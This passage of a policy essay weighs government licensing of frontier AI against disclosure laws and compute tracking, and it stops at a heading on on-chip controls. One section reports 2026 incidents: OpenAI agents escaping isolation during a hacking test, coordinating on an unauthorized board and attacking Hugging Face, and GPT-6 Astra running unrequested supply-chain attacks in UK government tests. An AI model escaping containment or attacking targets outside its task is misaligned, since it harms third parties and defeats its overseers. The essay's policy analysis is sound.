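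Anderljung has meanwhile worked on other kinds of oversight. His staff page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Markus Anderljung*, lists him as a vice-chair drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes work on third-party reviews of companies' compliance. This work doesn't mean he has given up on licensing, since a licensing authority would need both good standards and people able to check them.

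Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate in 2026 of a government veto, even though it would restrain his own company. On June 10 he published an essay calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model as it blocks an unsafe airplane from taking off. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the accompanying plan would also let officials reverse a release that had already happened.

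The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated is much weaker than the airplane comparison suggests. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator is satisfied with it. Under the draft, a company could release and use a model unless the government persuaded a judge that it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Requiring the government to convince a judge protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it gives up much of what a license is for. If a model's abilities can stay hidden for months, nobody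 may be able to prove an imminent threat until the weights have spread.

### Bostrom's black ball

Bostrom, whose views on surveillance Thierer attacks, makes a more general argument for prevention and gives a much more frightening account of what it could require. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

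Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could try to ban the research, but other physicists would rediscover the method. Governments couldn't remove all the glass, metal and batteries. The threat of prison wouldn't be enough either, because a few people would destroy a city whatever happened to them. If they made up one in a million of the world's population, a proportion he thinks is probably too low, there would be about 8,000 of them.

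Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual who plans an illegal act, and no institution can reliably stop states from fighting or racing each other. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

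If an invention made hugely destructive bombs easy to build, punishment would be useless, so Nick Bostrom argues that states would need "preventive policing" to notice and stop anyone who began preparing an attack. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags and can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. A state might have to build it before any such invention appeared, because the warning time could be days or even hours.

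Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. People who knew cameras recorded everything they said might stop saying anything unusual. A surveillance network kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever took power could switch it on. If a bad ideology or a special interest captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests some protections, such as a design that works only if several independent parties consent. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. But he does not reach an overall conclusion about whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

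Critics often treat the panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, correctly points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for particular "black balls" (his term for technologies that would by default destroy civilization), such as a germ that one person could use to kill billions. This distinction matters for AI because only some of the dangers people fear from it are of that kind.

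One fear is that a powerful model will let any malicious person build a weapon. If such models became cheap enough to train at home, Bostrom's reasoning would support surveillance of homes. The other fear, which he mentions in a note, is of a race in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A race among a handful of companies would justify authority over those companies, and some agreement between states if the companies are in different countries, but it would not justify making people wear cameras.

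Bostrom also expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need special equipment that only a few people can use for several years. Licensing makes most sense in such a period. He proposes something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order so that not everyone owned a synthesis machine. Large AI developers could likewise sell supervised access to a model. But licensing alone can't keep the period from ending. When training becomes cheap, the government will have to rely on whatever defenses society has built by then, or extend its surveillance as the critics predict.

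### What happened in 2026

Supporters of licensing relied on forecasts in 2023, but they now point to events, above all the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes one of the messages as "We should obey collective".

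According to the same press release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 and says the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, so a little over a week seems closer. Either way, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it.

This incident is good evidence for parts of the argument. Agents attacked an outside company without instructions to do so, their developer didn't notice in time, and the harm fell on someone who hadn't agreed to any of it. But it is weak evidence that AI will soon cause a catastrophe. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, which is very different from trying to seize power or hurt people. The quoted messages are alarming, but they do not prove that the agents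 had lasting goals of their own, because language models can produce dramatic text for many reasons.

Because the model involved in the breach was unreleased, a license would have applied only if it covered internal use. Such a license could have required stronger isolation, although an inspector might have missed the same flaw that OpenAI missed. The agents also escaped during a test of their hacking ability, which is the sort of test a licensing authority would demand. That test did not meet the 2023 white paper's recommendation that such tests be safe to perform.

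The second piece of evidence is OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only about seven months earlier. In 2023 Anderljung, Korinek and their co-authors listed the ability to carry out catastrophic cyberattacks among the capabilities that could justify a license, and OpenAI's assessment suggests that a model may now have it. But a model that can carry out attacks won't necessarily be used for them, and defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI also restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group, although no statute required a license. Opponents of licensing can cite this as responsible conduct, while supporters can reply that the next company may not do the same.

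The third comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Astra. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others will install. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed one against targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs. The more capable model misbehaved more often, which counts against the hope that models will become better behaved as they improve. However, the attacks took place in a full simulation, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The 29.2 percent measures how often one model misbehaved in a test designed to reveal such behavior, and it cannot be converted into a probability of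 real-world disaster.

Together these findings make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they provide much less evidence about whether a license would have prevented any of it.

### When would a license be worth its dangers?

A simple comparison can separate these questions. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without licensing, r the share of that risk that licensing would remove, and L the loss if the catastrophe happened. On the other side, let C be the cost of compliance, including useful products that arrive late or never, q the chance that licensing leads to serious overreach, and O the loss from that overreach. All of them should cover the same period. Licensing is worth having if

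p × r × L > C + q × O

Suppose that p is 1 percent, r is 0.3, L is 1,000, C is 1 and q is 20 percent. The benefit is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3. If the loss from overreach is 5, the total cost is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, and licensing passes. If the loss from overreach is 50, the total cost is 11, and licensing fails. The break-even point is a loss from overreach of 10, or 1 percent of the loss from the catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, as are the variations below.

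| Case | Benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O = 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| O = 50 | 3 | 11 | No |
| O = 50, but safeguards cut q to 2% | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| O = 50, but p is 10% | 30 | 11 | Yes |
| O = 5, but r is only 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| O = 1,000 | 3 | 201 | No |

People who disagree about licensing often disagree about p. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". At that figure, the benefit would be 75, and licensing would pass unless the harm from overreach exceeded 370. But the estimate is one man's judgment, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes less final than the one L represents.

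The value of r deserves more attention. With the original numbers, a license that removed less than a tenth of the risk would not repay the cost of compliance, even if officials behaved well. A license could easily remove that little if the dangerous model came from a country without licensing, or from a developer the regulator never found. The incidents of 2026 may justify a higher p, but advocates of licensing still have to show that it would work.

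The harm from overreach could also be far greater than 50. Most abuses can be reversed. A court can lift an unlawful order, and a company whose model officials delayed for a year can sell it the year after. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be so bad largely because nobody could recover from it, and nobody could recover from permanent authoritarian control either. If a government held the most powerful AI, denied it to everyone else and used it to watch its citizens, elections and revolutions might never remove it, and every later generation would bear the loss. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers the permanent ruin of humanity's future as well as human extinction, so O could be about as large as L.

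With a 20 percent chance of overreach, raising its cost, O, to 1,000 and leaving the other numbers unchanged would make licensing worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 67 percent. But an agency is far more likely to delay a competitor's model than to help end democracy, so the worst outcome should have its own, lower probability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of ordinary overreach costing 5, and a separate 0.1 percent chance of permanent control costing 1,000. Each adds 1 to the expected cost. Compliance brings the total to 3, which equals the benefit, so licensing would be worthwhile only if the chance of permanent control were below 0.1 percent.

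Nobody can measure a probability that small, but people can still ask whether a particular law would raise or lower it, and they should count only the danger the license adds. The government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 without any licensing statute, so rejecting a license would not have prevented that order. A private developer with an unrivaled AI system might also seize lasting control, and a license could make that less likely. But a licensing office would give an aspiring autocrat a list of every powerful model and a legal way to shut down those he didn't control. The most useful law for him would let one official grant and revoke every permit, with no court review or expiry date.

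## The case for regulation without licenses

A law that requires AI companies to disclose what they are doing, but gives officials no power to stop them, would be of little use to an aspiring autocrat. Supporters of such a law think it could still remove much of the danger from AI. They agree with advocates of licensing that the market alone will not manage the most dangerous systems, but they doubt that anyone yet knows enough to decide which models to permit. They therefore want the government to learn about the industry first and keep the option of stricter rules.

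### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers, whatever models they are training. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Ball joined the White House science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

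They prefer this trigger partly because of what happened to SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required safety plans and reasonable care from developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by spending more computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

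Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing used when one model writes training data for another, or whether a failed run counts twice if the developer restarts it. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them under the threshold, and regulators would then have a reason to investigate how each company trains its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these investigations would cost a great deal and make nobody safer. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would work even worse, because a company could stay outside it by not looking for them.

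Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules based on how people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. They point out that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. If a developer has accidentally trained a model to deceive people, its users are also unlikely to notice.

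Some risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or dozens of small models might together cause harm that none could cause alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does. The United States therefore regulates many financial firms as institutions but approves drugs one by one.

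A covered company might have to report regularly on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, including in models it is still training. A stricter law could require independent auditors or a chief risk officer who answers to the board. The strictest version they describe resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspections. They endorse some form of transparency and take no position on the rest. Their proposal therefore specifies whom to regulate, and a supporter of licensing could adopt the same trigger.

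If a developer split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid regulation, courts and regulators already have ways to treat them as one company, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be easy to spot. The authors admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They write that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

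### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose avoiding heavy rules now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI systems could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what those systems will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

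They object to early rules because governments predict technology badly. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. But they also do not trust the market to handle everything. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and an AI system could become comparably important to armies.

Supporters of regulation without licenses would start by having developers publish their safety policies and give a federal agency the more sensitive details. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own plans. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if no one had broken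 a law. The government would also hire more experts, test models itself and help companies protect their model weights from foreign spies.

The word "radical" refers mainly to the spending. Winter and Bullock think a measure can be worth funding even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted, because a small improvement in how such a transition goes would be so valuable. They are much less willing to burden innovation.

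They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and they want an agency, not the legislature, to define "frontier model" so that the definition can keep up with the technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system in January 2025, so SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been out of date within months. But an agency that can rewrite the definition can also extend its own reach without a vote in Congress, which makes overreach of scope easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger carries less of this risk, since a law based on it would need fewer updates.

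Winter and Bullock try to limit the danger of abuse by relying on oversight by Congress and the White House, and they deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their program. Their example of abuse is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. They think the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. This example weakens their answer, because White House oversight offers little protection against abuse by the administration itself.

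### Defenses at the point of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into protecting the targets of attacks. They expect safeguards inside a model to miss a lot of misuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. The same reasoning favors repairing software before attackers find its flaws, and keeping hospitals able to work when their computers fail.

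Unlike licensing, this approach does not depend on finding every developer. A hospital that can survive a cyberattack is protected whether the attacker uses a licensed model, a foreign model or one trained in secret. The approach also gives officials no new power over what companies may build.

Better defenses would also weaken the case for a license. In the earlier example, a license had a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2 when overreach was mild. If better defenses halved the chance of catastrophe, the benefit would fall to 1.5, and the license would do more harm than good. Nobody knows whether defenses could reduce the risk by anything close to half.

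Resilience is most likely to work against dangers that resemble familiar ones, such as fraud and hacking. An engineered disease could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine, and a system that had escaped human control might look for any weakness that remained. Resilience also takes time, since thousands of hospitals and utilities would each have to change their equipment. Ball and Ramakrishnan support a massive investment in resilience if dangerous models spread, but they expect defenders to need frontier models themselves. Somebody would therefore still have to oversee the companies that make those models.

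### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto of SB 1047, state legislators shifted from liability toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They produced California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later retraining, and reserve their main duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that spent billions on training but sold nothing would escape most of these duties, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

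| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on models at release | Much the same, plus a filing on ownership | Much the same, plus a filing on ownership and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
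| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger.

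New York's law started out stronger. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing some dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it almost word for word with California's weaker law, and legislators negotiated a few stricter provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final act, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says she signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office and the attorney general will share enforcement. Summaries of the act disagree about the penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives a figure of $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the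 limit at $1 million per violation.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

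### Can disclosure stop a dangerous training run?

Advocates of licensing reply that none of this would let an official stop a training run that looked dangerous, and they are right about the state laws. A California developer can comply fully with SB 53, conclude that its next model is risky, tell the state so and continue training, unless it has promised otherwise in its own framework.

The audits don't close this gap. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards. A developer that promised to halt training at the first sign of deception could fail its audit, while one that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would probably pass. That gives a careful company a reason to promise less. A federal draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum compares with the state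 laws, would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, but somebody else would still have to act on a bad report.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A company in a close race could decide to pay it. Bad publicity and lawsuits might matter more, and the documents the company had to publish would help its critics and anyone who sued it.

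Advocates of licensing also point out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. This objection applies more to SB 53's release reports than to the whole law, because the safety framework and the regular risk summaries cover internal use. But California might not have learned of the breach from a mandatory incident report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the OpenAI agents' use of an unauthorized message board counted.

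Legislators could fix this without creating a license. The federal draft would count some incidents in which nobody had yet been harmed, so officials would hear of more near misses, though still after they happened.

Winter and Bullock would answer that the government can adopt stronger powers once it has information showing that it needs them, but their own evidence makes that doubtful. They note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and they argue that governments must start building expertise now because it takes years. If Congress is that slow, the weeks between a warning and a disaster may be too short for it to create a power to stop a model. The executive would then be tempted to stretch an old law, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A legislature could reduce this problem by passing a narrow emergency power in advance, such as the stop order in the FRONTIER Act or the court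 order in Anthropic's draft bill. That would still fall short of a license, but it would give up the simplest protection against abuse, which is to give no official the power at all.

### Can reporting duties grow into permission?

Opponents of regulation fear that reporting requirements will eventually lead to licensing. The R Street Institute includes the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, even though the act doesn't give officials the power to approve or reject anything.

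The Illinois Senate's text provides the best evidence for their fear. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every year. This requirement works as registration because the bill gives the agency no stated power to refuse a complete statement, though it resembles a license in making the activity illegal without the paperwork. A company that failed to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a negligible sum for any frontier developer.

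Legislators could still turn this filing into a license by adding one sentence that let the agency reject it. The agency would already have staff, a list of developers, and a source of money, since the bill makes large developers share the agency's estimated cost of administering the law. That funding could strengthen the tendency to grow that Niskanen described, because the legislature would not be paying for the growth.

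The state laws have also become stricter in some ways. California gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York and Illinois cut that to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits, all within ten months. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so one strict state can affect the whole country. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. That finding has no legal force, but it shows lawmakers already have an expansion in mind.

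But reporting duties can also disappear. The federal government abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. New York dropped a planned power to bar releases before it took effect, and California replaced a vetoed bill on safety duties and liability with one on disclosure. The federal draft that would license auditors would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. So far, the states have added reporting duties while retreating from stronger controls, which is evidence against the view that each report is a step toward requiring permission.

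The record is too short to settle the matter. Two of the three laws have not taken effect, and no state has yet had to respond to an AI disaster, which is when Higgs's theory predicts the largest expansion of government power. But Congress had never passed a reporting law when the push for a federal license began in 2026. Senator Schiff introduced a bill requiring approval for releases after a year in which AI agents had attacked a real company. Blocking disclosure rules would therefore not reliably prevent a license, and without those rules, the officials in charge of licensing would know less about the companies they were regulating.

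## How a regulator would detect unlicensed training

Officials learn about developers who obey the law through registration and reporting. To find a developer who trains a powerful model without permission, a regulator has to look for something the developer needs and few other people own, which in most proposals is chips.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why a regulator would track computing power. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Officials can count chips, and a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy data, code or a finished model. Very few companies make these chips. TSMC alone produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification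 of Frontier AI*.

Sastry's co-authors include Anderljung and Belfield, who have both argued for licensing, but the group does not agree on which controls, if any, are desirable. It warns that badly designed controls could expose private information and concentrate power, and it recommends excluding small-scale computing from them.

Counting hardware avoids part of the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, that nobody is sure which operations belong to a training run. But a chip count shows only what a developer could train, and a regulator also needs to know what the developer is training.

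### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose that a developer wants to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run uses 40 percent of this capacity because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, the developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

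The chip speed can be checked using an American export rule that measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, or 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

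The other two inputs are assumptions. At 30 percent utilization, the developer would need about 43,000 chips and 60 megawatts, and at 50 percent, about 26,000 chips and 36 megawatts. Using chips twice as fast would halve the number of chips needed.

At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware would cost about $1.3 billion. A developer could also rent it, so a regulator would need information from the companies that sell chips and from those that rent them out.

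### Chip sales records and registries

Chipmakers know their direct customers, and the US government already collects some of this information for exports. A Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients if the supplier reports every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

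A registry would let regulators track chips after the first sale. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their policy options. The manufacturer could give each chip an identity number and record its first buyer, and later owners could report resales, much as car owners do. Officials could then search for anyone who held tens of thousands of chips without a license.

The registry would mostly expose cloud companies and AI developers, whose purchases reveal their plans for expansion. Rivals would pay well for that information. Ordinary people would not appear in the registry unless it also covered gaming cards.

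Neither sales records nor a registry would show what the chips are used for. A company with 32,000 of them might be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or simulating new drugs. The monthly reports also cover only exports, so a domestic licensing agency would need similar reports on chips installed in the United States.

### Power use and satellite images

An electric utility learns about a 45-megawatt data center before it opens, because the operator has to arrange a grid connection. Satellite images can show the construction site, the cooling equipment and the substation. Companies already sell such images, so a regulator would need little new authority to use them.

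Power records are more useful when officials can compare them with chip records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If an operator reported 5,000 chips, which should draw about 7 megawatts, but the data center drew 45 megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

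A regulator looking for data centers that draw tens of megawatts would have no use for household electricity records, which are sensitive because they can reveal when a family is at home or asleep. A typical American home draws a little over one kilowatt. Data center operators would lose some secrecy about where and how fast they were building.

This method is weak because 45 megawatts is no longer unusual. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips, lost its contract with a single Malaysian landlord in April. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* puts the capacity involved at 68.4 megawatts. Koonin is right here that a training run looks like a weather forecast from outside. Power use and pictures can give a regulator a list of buildings to ask about, but they can't show which one is being used for unlicensed training.

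### Know-your-customer checks

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know much more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies the government before training a highly capable model, and the provider confirms that notice before granting access to a large cluster. The board notes that this system could support licensing, since providers would deny large clusters to developers without a license. It compares the checks to banks' checks for money laundering and airlines' checks on passengers.

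Under such a system, the regulator would learn who was renting a large amount of computing power, who owned that customer and how much it used. The provider would not have to read the customer's code or data. The checks would not cover small customers, at least at first. They would also miss developers that own their data centers, because no provider would report them, and the largest developers own a great deal of hardware.

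A version of these checks now exists, though it targets foreign companies rather than unlicensed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the November rule to stop companies in restricted countries from using data centers in third countries to rent chips they may not buy (BIS, 2026). A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

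"Knows" here includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are restricted companies, and the rule also applies when a customer uses the chips to train a model for such a company. If the data center refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An earlier rule, published in January in the Federal Register (2026), set a similar condition on chip sales to China itself, requiring the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users.

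The government has in effect made private companies its inspectors. A chip supplier in California has to ask a data center in Malaysia who owns its customers. This spares officials from watching everyone themselves, but a cautious supplier may ask for more than the law requires or refuse a lawful customer.

The rule's threshold is also far below the FRONTIER Act's. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 percent utilization would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the cluster in the example is about 43 times as large. So the government already requires customer checks for clusters much too small for the training runs that licensing bills cover. It does so to limit China's total computing power, but the rule suggests that such checks may not stay confined to giant clusters.

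Critics of regulators have a better argument about how BIS acquired this power. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS then issued the rule although the bill had not become law. People who expect agencies to stretch old laws would predict this. Congress may now supply the missing authority. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, also contains provisions against remote access.

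### Whistleblowers

Hardware records don't establish what a cluster is being used for, but the engineers who run it usually know. An employee can describe a model's purpose, the size of a run and what managers said about the license. Running 32,000 chips also takes a sizable staff, so there is a fair chance somebody will object.

Beyond the employee protections in California's SB 53, the closest proposal is the federal Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which targets chip smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information led to and forbid employers to retaliate against them. It would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which is rather long for a 90-day training run.

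Whistleblowing doesn't require routine monitoring, because the government learns something only when someone comes forward. A report may still expose trade secrets or colleagues' private messages, and a large reward could tempt an employee with a grudge to exaggerate. The method also detects nothing if nobody talks, so a regulator can't conclude from a lack of reports that no unlicensed training is taking place.

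### Inspections

Inspection is the only method now available that can reliably establish what a cluster has been used for. An inspector can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records, question the staff and read the logs of which programs ran. With enough authority, the inspector can also examine the training code and the model itself.

On-site inspection exposes more confidential information than any other detection method. A developer's training methods and weights may be worth billions of dollars, and a cloud provider's servers hold other companies' data. Whether officials would need a warrant is a separate legal question, but even a lawful inspection could collect more than the suspicion behind it justifies. If the only question is whether a run passed 10²⁶ operations, the inspector needs the usage logs and has no reason to copy the weights.

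BIS agents already carry out "end-use checks", visiting foreign buyers to see whether exported chips are where they should be. Nvidia plans its own physical checks after shipments arrive, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These checks mostly establish whether the buyer has the chips, and only on the day of the visit. To detect unlicensed training, inspectors would need to know how the chips had been used over the previous three months.

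The UN board describes a method called confidential computing that could reveal less. A protected part of the chip runs a program that the developer and the evaluator have both reviewed. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and each learns only the result. Some recent chips support this, though the board doubts that it would withstand every government's attempts to break in. The method is much more useful for testing a model that a regulator already knows about than for finding an unknown one.

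### On-chip controls

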